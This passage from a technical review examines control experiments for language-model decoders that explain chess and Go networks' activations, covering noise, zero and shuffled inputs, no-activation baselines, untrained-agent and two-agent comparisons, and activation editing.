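Each of these controls takes the least compute when applied at test time to an already trained decoder. But a decoder that received real activations in every training example has not learned to answer without them, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of the game.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five vision models on 4,751 questions with and without the images. At least one of the five was right without the image on 46.1% of the questions. GPT-5.5, however, returned an empty answer in 78.9% of cases without the image and 38.4% with it, so a low score without images would mostly reflect missing answers. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that refusals also varied by model and type of question. Without images, Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions,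 while Qwen3-VL-32B refused none.

A model can also fall back on a fixed answer. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA, an open vision model, scored 94% on 300 yes-or-no questions with the pictures and 50% without them. The error rates show that without the pictures, the model answered "no" every time. The correct answer to half the questions was "no", so the 50% score doesn't measure what the model could have worked out from the wording.

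Lucky guesses cause the opposite error by making a model appear to know answers it only guessed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra three times on each of 522 visual reasoning tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts, roughly what chance would produce on questions with two possible answers. Repeating each question is an easy precaution with game decoders too, because many natural questions about a position, such as "Is White better?", have only a few possible answers.

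### Noise, zeros and silent thoughts

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, compared six test-time conditions on a single chess model, and the results show how much the choice of replacement matters. The experiment involved no separate agent. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to use *latent thoughts*, meaning that at four places before its written answer, the model takes its own last-layer activations as input instead of a word. Like LLAMIA's 32 vectors, these thoughts fill places that would normally hold words.

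The model received the position in FEN and had to name a move. Kshirsagar replaced the four thoughts in different ways and tested the model on 1,000 positions. The fixed vector in the second row is an average of thoughts from 30 other boards, and the noise has the same length as that average. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of readable answers that contained a legal move.

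| What filled the four places | Readable answers | Legal moves | Legal moves among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real thoughts | 100.0% | 56.7% | 57% |
| One fixed average vector | 100.0% | 56.5% | 57% |
| Noise | 100.0% | 55.5% | 56% |
| Nothing (places removed) | 100.0% | 54.7% | 55% |
| Padding tokens | 83.3% | 46.1% | 55% |
| Zeros | 19.0% | 11.3% | 59% |

The effects of the fixed vector and the noise were too small to distinguish from chance. Removing the places caused a small but statistically significant drop of two points. Zeros lowered the rate of legal moves by 45 points, but mostly because the scoring software couldn't read many of the answers. When the model produced a readable answer, its move was legal about as often as usual. A test using only zeros would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model relied heavily on its thoughts. The readable cases may have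 been easier positions, so the last column isn't a perfect comparison, but it suggests that zeros impaired the model's ability to give readable answers more than its ability to choose legal moves.

Zeros are a poor replacement for the activations because the model never encounters an all-zero vector in training. Padding tokens, which fill up short inputs, have a similar problem. Models are trained with them masked, so making the model process them did more harm than removing the positions entirely.

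Kshirsagar also found that noise was harmless because the thought vectors were nearly the same for every board, so they held almost no information about the position for the noise to destroy. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The results come from one training run and concern whether moves were legal rather than how good they were. The model matched Stockfish's top choice only about 10% of the time, which Kshirsagar says is close to the rate for random legal moves.

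*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) found the same order of effects in a model that solves mathematics problems. Replacing the activations with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, while skipping the latent step lowered accuracy by 19 points and using a random vector of the same length lowered it by 9.5. The paper drew the opposite conclusion, that the latent step contributes to the model's answers.

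Part of the disagreement may come from how they chose the test problems. Kshirsagar points out that the 100% starting point arises because they tested only problems the model had already solved using its latent step. Such a set has no wrong answers for a replacement to correct. In the chess test, which did include wrong answers, noise made 33 of the 567 legal moves illegal and 21 illegal moves legal, so the share of legal moves across all 1,000 positions fell by 1.2 points. It would have fallen by 5.8 points if the test had included only the 567 positions where the model's original move was legal.

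The same precautions apply to a decoder that reads a game network. Testing it on all positions, not just those it normally gets right, avoids exaggerating the effect. Shuffled activations or noise of the right size are safer than zeros. Counting unreadable answers and refusals separately shows whether the decoder has stopped working altogether.

Some bridges also limit how the activations can be removed. The method in *Activation Oracles* divides each vector by its own length, so a vector of zeros isn't a valid input. In QUEEN, setting the learned number α to zero switches the bridge off completely, as at the start of training. But QUEEN's decoder later learned to write explanations with the bridge on, so it might still behave oddly with the bridge off. A developer could avoid this problem by withholding the activations from a random share of the training examples. The decoder would then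 learn to answer without them, so removing them would be a fair test.

### Retraining under the control

The alternative to a test-time change is the *no-activation baseline*, a new decoder trained on the same questions in the same way but without the activations. Its input at test time has the same form as in training, so unfamiliar input won't make it output nothing or answer "no" to every question. Zeros can even replace the activations, because the new decoder is trained with them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used zeros in this way for conditional probing.

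The retrained no-activation baseline measures how well a decoder can do with only the question and any accompanying text, but it doesn't measure how far the original decoder depends on the activations. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) makes this distinction for systems that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models that receive only the second sentence do better than chance, so the dataset contains clues in that sentence. This result doesn't show whether a model that receives both sentences relies on those clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about judges of AI agents' mistakes.

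Suppose a no-activation baseline correctly predicts an agent's move in 80% of positions and the full decoder does so in 85%. The full decoder might be reading the move from the activations every time, with some errors, or guessing most of the time and reading only a few moves. Shuffling the activations across positions at test time would help distinguish these cases. The full decoder's accuracy should fall sharply if it reads every move, but stay near 80% if it mostly guesses.

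A low baseline score can also mislead. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), researchers hid a code word in each of the two sentences so that the two words together gave away the answer but neither did alone. Models that saw only one sentence couldn't use the code, so their scores didn't reveal that a model that saw both could reach perfect accuracy without understanding either sentence.

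Board recovery works the same way. The decoder needs both chess knowledge and the board to answer well. If it can get the board only from the activations, the no-activation baseline will do badly even if the decoder doesn't use the agent's own assessment.

### LLAMIA's control experiments

Harini and colleagues ran the most extensive set of these controls on a decoder for a game network. They retrained for every control except a comparison with an untrained model, so none of the results shows the effect of altering the finished LLAMIA's activations.

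The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter versions. The first two columns show the percentage of human moves matched, the first in ordinary online games and the second in less typical ones (grandmaster games, games under time pressure, and games between players of very different strength). The puzzle columns show rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship. "Explanation" measures the overlap in words and word pairs with human explanations of moves, and "commentary" is GPT-4o's score from 0 to 1.

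| Version | Ordinary games | Less typical games | Puzzle difficulty | Puzzle interest | Explanation | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, trained | 34 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 16.1 | 0.13 |
| Vectors from another board encoder | 39 | 28 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 23.1 | 0.29 |
| Engine's text output, untrained | 39 | 33 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 18.8 | 0.15 |
| Engine's text output, trained | 45 | 39 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 33.2 | 0.40 |
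| Activations, no reinforcement learning | 51 | 46 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 38.5 | 0.58 |
| Activations only | 53 | 48 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 45.2 | 0.73 |
| Activations and text (LLAMIA) | 53 | 49 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 45.8 | 0.75 |

Harini and colleagues trained the language model alone on the same data and gave it every test position as FEN, so its low scores show that training Qwen3 on these tasks wasn't enough. However, the fairer no-activation baseline for the full LLAMIA is the trained version that receives BT4's top moves, evaluations and preferred lines as text. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the activations, which improve the results on every task.

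The result is clearest for puzzle interest, where the engine's text raised the correlation only from 0.07 to 0.08, while the activations raised it to 0.52. The activations supplied something that Qwen3 didn't get from the FEN or from BT4's written evaluation. But the correct answers come from the votes of people who solved the puzzles, so the result doesn't show whether LLAMIA used BT4's assessment of the position or some other pattern that predicts what people enjoy.

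The version with only activations did almost as well as the full LLAMIA, so LLAMIA's scores can't depend mainly on copying from the text. Harini and colleagues kept the text anyway, because without it the decoder sometimes made mistakes about the board. This is slightly worrying for anyone who wants to use the activations as a complete description of the position.

Harini and colleagues also checked whether better wording could explain LLAMIA's gains in explanation and commentary. They inserted the engine's output into a fixed three-line template, which scored 29.4 for explanation and 0.31 for commentary. When GPT-5 rewrote the template in more natural language, the scores rose only to 32.1 and 0.39, far below LLAMIA's.

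#### A different board encoder

For the second row of the table, Harini and colleagues filled the same 32 places with vectors from ChessCLIP, a network that encodes the board but isn't a chess engine. This version apparently received no engine text either, since it never scored higher than the trained version with text. It scored five points higher than the language model alone on ordinary games and 0.16 higher on commentary, but barely higher on the puzzle tasks.

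So neither the extra places nor just any encoding of the board can account for LLAMIA's results. Harini and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes specifically from the agent's internal state. The experiment supports that conclusion only if ChessCLIP's vectors describe the board about as fully as BT4's do, and the reported scores don't show whether they do.

#### Partial shuffling

To test whether the vectors need to match the position, Harini and colleagues retrained LLAMIA with four or eight of its 32 vectors replaced by the corresponding vectors from other randomly chosen examples. The decoder still received the engine's text.

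| Vectors swapped | Puzzle interest | Commentary | Puzzle difficulty | Ordinary games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 53 |
| 4 of 32 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 52 |
| 8 of 32 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 50 |
| No activations, text only | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 45 |

Swapping more vectors steadily lowered performance even though the total number of vectors stayed the same, so extra room for computation can't be the whole explanation. Harini and colleagues describe the decline as fastest for puzzle interest and slowest for human moves. The declines look much more alike as a share of the advantage over the text-only version. Swapping four vectors removed 12 to 14% of that advantage on each task, and swapping eight removed 31 to 38%.

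Missing information may not explain all of this loss. In a separate experiment, a version of LLAMIA trained with only eight vectors scored 0.65 on commentary, while the version with 24 correct vectors and eight wrong ones scored 0.63. The wrong vectors therefore seem to have lowered the score themselves, perhaps because the decoder couldn't distinguish them from the correct ones.

There is no result for swapping all 32 vectors. The main text describes a "collapse" toward the text-only version, but with eight vectors swapped, LLAMIA was still much closer to its normal performance. The trend may not extend to a complete shuffle, because partial and complete damage can have very different effects. *Seeing without Looking* found that blacking out half of the picture reduced LLaVA's accuracy only from 94% to 88%, while removing the whole picture reduced it to 50%. A complete shuffle with retraining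 would probably bring LLAMIA down to the text-only level, since the decoder would learn to ignore the useless vectors. A complete shuffle at test time would reveal more about how the finished decoder works and would need no training.

#### Scores that don't match

Some of LLAMIA's scores differ between the paper's tables. Its score is 49% in one table and 57% in another for less typical games, 53% or 56% for ordinary games, 45.8 or 50.3 for explanation, and 0.71 or 0.67 for puzzle difficulty. In the shuffling experiment, the version with four swapped vectors scored 0.68 on puzzle difficulty, so the swap either slightly hurt performance or made no real difference, depending on which of LLAMIA's scores is right. The results for puzzle interest and commentary are the safest to rely on, because their scores are the same throughout and the gap between the activations and the text is much larger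 than any of these discrepancies.

### The Go results

The Go experiment has fewer controls. Given only text, Qwen3-14B matched 13% of the moves of 5 kyu players and 19% of those of 5 dan players. The decoder with KataGo's activations matched 48% and 50%.

The gap of 35 and 31 points looks much bigger than the effect in chess, but it may include the benefit of training as well as that of the activations, because Harini and colleagues don't state that they trained the text-only Qwen3 on the task. A better comparison is with a trained decoder that received KataGo's top moves as text. It matched 36% and 39%, and the activations added 12 and 11 points. Smaller decoders also did better with activations than with text, and the four-billion-parameter version with activations, at 40% and 42%, did better than the largest one with text.

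Harini and colleagues report no test with shuffled activations for Go and none with an alternative board encoder, so board recovery remains a possible explanation. The shapes that matter in Go extend in two dimensions, which makes the board hard to follow as text. KataGo's activations keep that layout, so they might help Qwen3 predict human moves just by showing it more clearly where the stones are.

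### A bridge that carries only the board would pass

QUEEN's four-stage curriculum covers only the board and the rules. Suppose its decoder then learned enough chess from books to choose good moves by itself. Without the activations, or with noise in their place, this decoder could only guess. With activations from another game, it would recommend sensible moves for that game's position, many of them illegal in the position being tested. Its scores would fall sharply under every control, even though it would be using BT5 only to locate the pieces.

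LLAMIA's results are harder to explain in this way because Qwen3 already had the board as FEN. Still, the illegal moves that Pleiss and colleagues counted suggest that language models can misread FEN, so a bridge that carried only the board might have helped. The ChessCLIP control counts against this explanation, but the decoder would also have scored poorly if ChessCLIP had given it an incomplete board.

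A simple check would be to ask both versions which piece stands on each square. If the ChessCLIP version made many more mistakes, its lower scores might come from reading the board less accurately rather than from lacking BT4's evaluation. Without this check, the controls show that LLAMIA uses information in BT4's activations that it can't get from the engine's written output, but that information could still be the board position in a form that is easier for Qwen3 to read.

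## Separating the agent's judgement from the board it is looking at

Shuffling gives the decoder activations from another position, which changes both the board they describe and the agent's assessment of it. To find out which the decoder uses, a researcher has to keep the board fixed and change only the assessment. Researchers can do this in four practical ways: by giving the decoder the same board as text, taking the activations from an untrained copy of the agent, showing two different agents the same board, or scoring only the positions where the agent's choice differs from the one the decoder would make by itself.

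### The board as text

If a decoder uses the activations only to find out where the pieces are, it should do about as well with a written list of them. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this with QUEEN. They removed BT5 and the cross-attention bridge and gave the decoder, SmolLM3, a list of every piece and its square. This version went through the same four-stage curriculum, then trained on the same explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol. A third version kept BT5 but skipped the curriculum. They compared all three versions before the rounds of self-improvement, which are expensive to run.

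| Version | Puzzles with an acceptable first move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|
| BT5 and curriculum | 73.9% | 1782 |
| Board as text and curriculum | 9.7% | 514 |
| BT5, no curriculum | 1.3% | 514 |

There were 1,000 tactical puzzles, and a move was acceptable if it lowered the expected win rate by less than 10 percentage points. The researchers gave the same rating of 514 to C1-4B, which lost all its games.

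The drop from 73.9% to 9.7% is good evidence that BT5 supplies the chess skill. The curriculum has no questions that require choosing a good move, and about 8,400 explanations are too few to teach tactics from scratch. The text version had the same questions and explanations but still couldn't play well.

SmolLM3's lack of chess knowledge makes the result easier to interpret. GPT-5.6-Sol solves 81.9% of these puzzles by the same measure without any agent. If it were the decoder, the text version would score about that much, leaving little room for the activations to improve the score. The text version's score with SmolLM3 suggests that SmolLM3 can solve about 10% of the puzzles from the board alone.

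That figure could be too low. The version with BT5 but no curriculum scored 1.3% even with all of the agent's activations available, so a decoder can fail because it hasn't learned to read its input. The text version may have had the same problem. QUEEN is trained on the curriculum through a bridge of about 470 million parameters while the decoder stays frozen. The text version has no bridge, and Bhaskar and colleagues don't explain what they trained instead or report how well it answered the curriculum's questions. If it often misread the list of pieces, 9.7% underestimates what a decoder could achieve through board recovery.

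The comparison also applies only to an early version of QUEEN. In each later round, the decoder trained on another 150,000 to 285,000 explanations, and its puzzle score eventually reached 91.6%. Some of that improvement is probably chess knowledge stored in the decoder's own weights, so board recovery is a more serious possibility for the finished QUEEN than for the early version.

### The board from an untrained agent

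A fairer control would keep the bridge and replace BT5 with a copy that has random weights. This copy has not learned which moves are good, but its activations still contain the board, because an Lc0 network takes the board directly as input. According to *UniMaia* (2026), 12 of the 112 input numbers for each square record which piece, if any, is there now.

Suppose the network's first step multiplies a square's list $x$ of 112 numbers by a random matrix $W$ to produce 1,024 numbers, $e = Wx$. Because there are more outputs than inputs, $W$ almost certainly has a left inverse, a matrix $W^{+}$ for which $W^{+}e = x$. Each input number is then exactly equal to a weighted sum of the activations. Later layers add to $e$ without replacing it, so their activations should also retain much of the information about the board.

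Othello-GPT is a useful contrast, since it never receives the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained this small language model on lists of Othello moves, with the task of predicting a legal next move. To know which discs are on the board, the model has to work out what each move flipped. They trained probes to recover each square's state (black, white or empty) from the activations, using both a linear probe and a nonlinear one with a hidden layer. These were the lowest error rates at any layer:

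| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. Probes on the untrained network did much better, at about 25%, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues attribute to random weights preserving some information about the moves. The right comparison for the trained network's 1.7% is therefore this 25%, and reporting only the trained network's score would have exaggerated how much the network had learned.

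But an untrained baseline is only reliable if the probe is good. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe recovered the same model's board with 99.6% accuracy when its labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of colours. The paper's linear probe on an untrained network reached only about 35%, which is worse than the 62% it got by guessing each square's most common state at each point in the game, without using activations. The probe on the untrained network must have learned very little, so 35% isn't a fair estimate of what the untrained activations contain.

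A probe can also do a simple version of board recovery. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) trained probes to predict where the next several moves of a puzzle would land. On a chess network with random weights, the probes were notably more accurate for the first two moves than for later ones. The random network had not calculated any moves, so the probes must have learned from the positions where such moves tend to go, and a language model can learn far more patterns of that kind.

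Neither 2026 group reports testing its decoder with an untrained agent. For QUEEN, the first step would be to train a new bridge on the random copy of BT5 and check that it could still answer the curriculum's questions about where the pieces stand. If it could, and the puzzle score remained near 10%, a failure to read the board could no longer explain the text version's poor result. If the score rose to 50%, much of the apparent benefit of BT5 would come from having the board in a convenient form.

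Even a large advantage for the trained agent wouldn't all come from its judgement. Its activations may also make attacks, pins and legal moves easier to read, and a decoder could use these facts to form its own evaluation of the position.

### Two agents, one board

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) reports a simple version of the two-agent comparison in Go. One agent learned by imitating 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, learned by reinforcement learning like AlphaGo Zero. Tomlin and colleagues gave both agents the same positions from about 9,500 games with comments by human reviewers. They then trained linear probes on the agents' activations to predict whether a comment would mention terms such as *ko* (a repeating capture) or *atari* (a threat to capture). They also trained probes for four board patterns, including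 walls and ladders, which they detected with handwritten rules.

Each probe's score is its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random position with the term or pattern above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for the patterns averaged 0.96 on the imitation agent and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo, and did best on early layers. Probes for the commentary terms averaged 0.68 and 0.70, and did better on later layers. Probes on an untrained copy of the imitation agent did significantly worse on the terms, so some of the information about them came from training.

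The two agents differed in architecture, training and strength, but their scores across terms had a correlation of 0.97, so terms that were easy to predict from one were also easy to predict from the other. The probes were probably finding features of a position that any competent Go network represents. This makes them useful for studying Go networks in general, but a decoder could use terms like *ko* and *atari* correctly for both agents without revealing anything specific to either.

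Probes predicted ladders, which are captures that can run across the board, less well from the imitation agent than from the other agent, and Tomlin and colleagues noticed that the imitation agent often misplayed them. They warn that the agents' input formats may explain the gap between the *ko* scores of 0.80 and 0.86. They make no causal claims about what either agent uses to choose a move.

#### Maia and Lc0

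For a decoder, the comparison should focus on positions where the two agents choose different moves. In chess, Lc0 and Maia are a suitable pair. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia as a set of nine networks based on Lc0's architecture but trained to predict human moves. Each network learned from 12 million online games by players in a single rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900.

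The Maia networks chose the same move as the strongest Lc0 network they were compared with in 57% to 63% of positions, depending on the Maia version. The test sets contained about 4.5 million positions, so each pair disagreed on more than 1.5 million. The rates would be different for a newer network such as BT4, but it shouldn't be difficult to find enough positions where the networks disagree.

The test would ask a decoder the same question about the same board twice, once with Maia's activations and once with Lc0's. In a disagreement position, the two correct answers differ. A decoder that takes only the board from the activations gets the same information both times, so its answer should not change and it can get at most one of the two right. By the earlier coin-toss calculation, such a decoder could score at most about 79% to 82% over all positions for this pair.

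The decoder could still identify the agent and predict its move from that. A decoder like LLAMIA can often predict a human move by itself when the prompt says that a club player is to move, and it could use Maia's activations as the same hint. A control would give another decoder the board as text and the agent's name. Only a score above that control's would show that the activations convey this agent's choice in this position. Comparing two Maia models would also help, because they are harder to tell apart and still disagree in 21% to 35% of positions.

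Separately trained networks also store information in different formats, so a bridge trained on Lc0 can't simply read Maia. One could train a bridge on both, but *UniMaia* suggests an easier option. It leaves an Lc0 network frozen and adds a branch that steers its moves towards human play, so the activations with and without steering might be similar enough for one bridge to read both.

Nobody appears to have run this test on a decoder. Agents trained under altered rules (described in a later section) would disagree with Lc0 for reasons harder for a decoder to guess.

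#### Weaker and stronger agents in LLAMIA

In the closest existing experiment, Harini and colleagues rebuilt LLAMIA with weaker Lc0 networks in place of BT4. They trained a new bridge for each network and repeated the reinforcement learning. The last three columns show results on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Agent | Parameters | Elo without search | Human moves | Commentary | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
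| T72 | 40 million | 2,010 | 44 | 52 | 38.7 |
| T80 | 109 million | 2,250 | 49 | 62 | 46.3 |
| T82 | 109 million | 2,292 | 51 | 66 | 48.9 |
| BT3 | 160 million | 2,510 | 53 | 71 | 51.7 |
| BT4 | 240 million | 2,810 | 56 | 75 | 56.9 |

All five agents receive the same boards, but the average rises with every step up in playing strength. If the decoder took only the board from the agents, and each network transmitted it equally well, their strength should make no difference. The rise is some of the best evidence that LLAMIA uses more than the board.

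But the stronger agents differ in other ways too. BT4 has 1,024 numbers per square and T72 only 256, so the bridge gets more input from BT4. T72 is a convolutional network, while the others are transformers. Harini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture, size and how well the bridge suits each network. The written engine output, which LLAMIA can read without the bridge, presumably improved as well. In the comparison by McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, the best match between Lc0's moves and human moves rose from 26% for a very weak version to 46% for the strongest. A decoder that copied a stronger engine's written recommendation would therefore predict more human moves.

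T80 and T82 give the best-controlled comparison because they have the same architecture and size. Replacing T80 with T82 raised the average by 2.6 points. The gains were two points on human moves and four on commentary, about the size of the error margins that Harini and colleagues give for those tasks, so this comparison is weak evidence. A better series would use copies of one network saved at different stages of its training, which would differ in skill but not in width or architecture.

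Puzzle interest doesn't fit the pattern. With T80 as the agent, the largest LLAMIA scored 55 on this task, higher than the 52 reported for BT4.

### What a small network finds in the same activations

Harini and colleagues also tested how much a simple reader could extract from BT4 by training a small network of about 0.7 million parameters on the activations from layer 14, the layer LLAMIA uses.

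| Task | Small network | LLAMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Human moves matched | 14% | 53% |
| Puzzle difficulty (rank correlation) | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Puzzle interest (rank correlation) | −0.07 | 0.52 |

The small network's correlation of −0.07 is no better than guessing, so it found nothing about puzzle interest in the activations that raised LLAMIA's score from 0.08 to 0.52. Harini and colleagues conclude that a simple predictor can't decode these human judgements directly from BT4's layer, but this doesn't establish what the language model contributes.

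Qwen3 could be contributing its own knowledge. It might use the vectors to recognise a sacrifice or a mating attack and then apply what it learned in training about the puzzles people enjoy. The main evidence against this is that the versions given the board in FEN had the same training and scored no higher than 0.08. However, Qwen3 may have been able to recognise a sacrifice from the vectors but not from FEN.

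LLAMIA also receives more information than the small network, which sees only the starting position. It is given the puzzle's solution and can request activations for positions later in the line. The largest version makes 1.9 such requests per question on average across all tasks. People vote on a puzzle after trying to solve it, so how the solution unfolds is likely to matter more than the starting position. The text-only version also had the solution, so the solution alone isn't enough, and the solution and the activations may be useful only together.

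Another possibility is that the small network didn't train properly, and its 14% score on human moves supports this. Layer 14 is close to BT4's output, so the move BT4 prefers should be easy to find there, and strong Lc0 networks choose the human's move far more than 14% of the time. Linear probes on the same layer could recover the best move two half-moves ahead in 89% of positions. The small network is therefore missing information that is almost certainly present, so its failure on puzzle interest is weak evidence about what BT4's activations contain.

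Training the same small network on the 32 vectors from the trained LLAMIA would be one way to decide between these explanations. If the network could predict puzzle interest, the bridge would already have extracted the relevant information, and Qwen3's knowledge wouldn't be needed to explain the result. If it still failed, the judgement would more likely be forming inside Qwen3.

### Scoring only the disagreements

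The last test needs no new training. A researcher gives the decoder, or a version trained without activations, the board as text and records its preferred move. The test then uses only positions where the agent prefers a different move. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the model given only text will match the agent in some of these positions on a second attempt. The decoder needs to beat the score from that second attempt when it reads the agent's activations.

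In many of the selected positions, the choice of move will hardly matter. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that all their Maia and Lc0 networks predicted human moves better when one move was clearly best, as when a player has to recapture a piece. Disagreements are likely to be concentrated where several moves are about equally good, and there the agent may give its top move only slightly more probability than the others. It would be fairer to score the decoder by the probability the agent assigns to the move the decoder names.

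Puzzles that an agent gets wrong avoid this problem. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies "forgotten" puzzles, where a chess network reaches the right first move in its intermediate layers but its final policy selects another. One experiment used 5,597 of them. The correct answer to "Which move does this network prefer?" is then the network's wrong move, but a decoder that is good at tactics would tend to name the solution. The question also needs careful wording, because a decoder such as QUEEN, which reads every depth of the agent, could accurately report what the middle layers found and still be wrong about the agent's choice.

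#### QUEEN's disagreements with BT5

Bhaskar and colleagues tested QUEEN on 1,000 positions with several good moves, where at least five moves were within three percentage points of the best expected win rate. QUEEN recommended BT5's move in only 46.2% of them. The 538 disagreements are good evidence that QUEEN doesn't merely copy BT5's policy.

The 462 agreements are harder to interpret. Choosing at random among five or more good moves would match BT5 at most 20% of the time, so QUEEN and BT5 clearly have something in common, but it could just be that both play good chess. In ordinary positions, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish and their strongest Lc0 network chose the same move 47% of the time, although they are separate engines. Unrelated players would probably agree less often in positions selected for having many good moves. Running GPT-5.6-Sol on the same 1,000 positions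 would show how much less, and so how much of QUEEN's agreement with BT5 is more than good chess would produce.

For someone who wants to know why BT5 made its choice, a more immediate problem is that in 53.8% of these positions, QUEEN's explanation supports a move that BT5 didn't rank first. A user can check BT5's policy and discard the explanation when BT5's top move is different.

Even when they match, the reasons don't have to be BT5's. QUEEN learned to give reasons from GPT-5.6-Sol's analyses and then from its own, which Qwen3.8-27B merged and Stockfish filtered. Nobody compared the reasons with what BT5 had computed. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version that read the same BT5 network but first learned to give reasons from explanations written by a program. That program searched for good lines with Stockfish's neural network but described them using features from Stockfish's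 older, handwritten evaluation function. This version was stronger than the original at each of the four stages they compared, with a rating of 2115 against 1782 at the first and 2497 against 2346 at the fourth.

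## Editing the activations to see whether the answer follows

Tests on disagreement positions depend on finding boards where the agent and the decoder happen to choose differently. A researcher can also create a disagreement by editing the activations. The board stays the same, but the edited activations now represent something the board doesn't show. A decoder that reads the activations should change its answer, while one that answers from its own knowledge of the real board should not.

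### A missing knight

Suppose it is White's turn. Black has a pawn on d5, White's knight on c3 attacks it, and only Black's knight on f6 defends it. Taking the pawn would cost White a knight, so the agent gives the capture a low probability. The test has five steps:

1. **Choose a feature.** Here it is the presence of a black knight on f6. The researcher needs to know how the agent represents it, for example from the weights of a linear probe that detects it.
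2. **Edit it.** The researcher subtracts that feature from the activations, then lets the agent compute its remaining layers from the edited numbers.
3. **Confirm that the agent follows.** Without the knight, taking on d5 wins a pawn, so the probability of the capture should rise sharply. If it doesn't, the edit has failed, and the decoder's answers to it prove nothing.
4. **Question the decoder.** The researcher asks which pieces defend d5, once with the original activations and once with the edited ones. The expected answer changes from "the knight on f6" to "none".
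5. **Score two sets of questions.** A program answers every question for the real board and for the same board without the knight. The knight also guards e4 and h7, so the answers about those squares should change too. The answer to "What is on b7?" should not.

If the decoder changes 80 of 100 relevant answers as expected but only 5 of 100 unrelated ones, its answers are following the edit. If it also changes 60 of the unrelated answers, the edit has probably damaged the activations more broadly. A language model's answers can vary between attempts, so the researcher also needs to ask each question twice without an edit. An edit of the same size in a random direction would show how often the expected change happens by chance.

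Bhaskar and colleagues included questions like these in QUEEN's curriculum. QUEEN's decoder has no text board, whereas LLAMIA's does, and what a decoder should say about d5 after the edit depends on that difference:

| How the decoder answers | Edited activations only | Edited activations and the real board as text |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the activations | A guess | The knight on f6 |
| Recovers the board from the activations only when there is no text | None | The knight on f6 |
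| Always recovers the board from the activations | None | None |
| Reads which squares the agent represents as defended | None | None |

Without the text, the edit reveals only a decoder that ignores the activations. Adding the text also reveals a decoder that uses the activations only when it has no other description of the board. But "the knight on f6" is a correct answer to a question about the board, so the question has to be about what the network represents. Even then, the decoder's training may never have included a conflict between the text and the activations, and the decoder may have no consistent way of resolving one.

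LLAMIA's decoder also gets a written list of the engine's preferred moves. If that list comes from the edited agent, the decoder can copy the new preference from the text. To prevent this, the researcher would have to leave the list out or take it from the unedited agent.

Erasing a piece can't distinguish between the last two rows of the table, because the board that the decoder recovers has no knight on it either. It also doesn't require editing, since the researcher could run the agent on a board without the knight and pass those activations to the decoder. Editing is necessary to change what the agent concludes without changing the pieces. If the activations still show the knight on f6 but represent d5 as undefended, a decoder that recovers the board should name the knight, and a decoder that reads the agent's assessment should say "none".

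### Edits that change how game networks play

The earliest edits of this kind were to Othello-GPT, the small language model that works out the board from a list of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used their nonlinear probes to change the disc that the activations represented on a square, and the model's next moves were then legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues later got the same result with linear probes. Both results came from the model trained on randomly generated games, and similar attempts on a model trained on human games worked poorly.

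#### Removing a piece and changing the skill level

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) made such edits work on human games. He trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in the records of 16 million chess games from Lichess. Linear probes recovered the contents of each square from the larger model's activations with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained copy.

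For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square. The game record in the prompt stayed the same. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on the real board and on a board without the piece. These are the results for the 16-layer model:

| Model | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal without the piece |
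|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% looks dramatic partly because Karvonen removed the piece that the model was about to move. After the edit, the share of moves that were legal on the imaginary board was 6.6 percentage points higher than the share that were legal on the real one. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving another piece onto its square. These moves are better evidence that the model treated the square as empty, because if the edit had only stopped the model from moving that piece, the new moves would have been legal on both boards.

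When Karvonen erased a pawn on c2, the probe's picture of the other pawns also became less distinct. A decoder might then make mistakes about those pawns even if it read the activations well, so the test needs unrelated questions.

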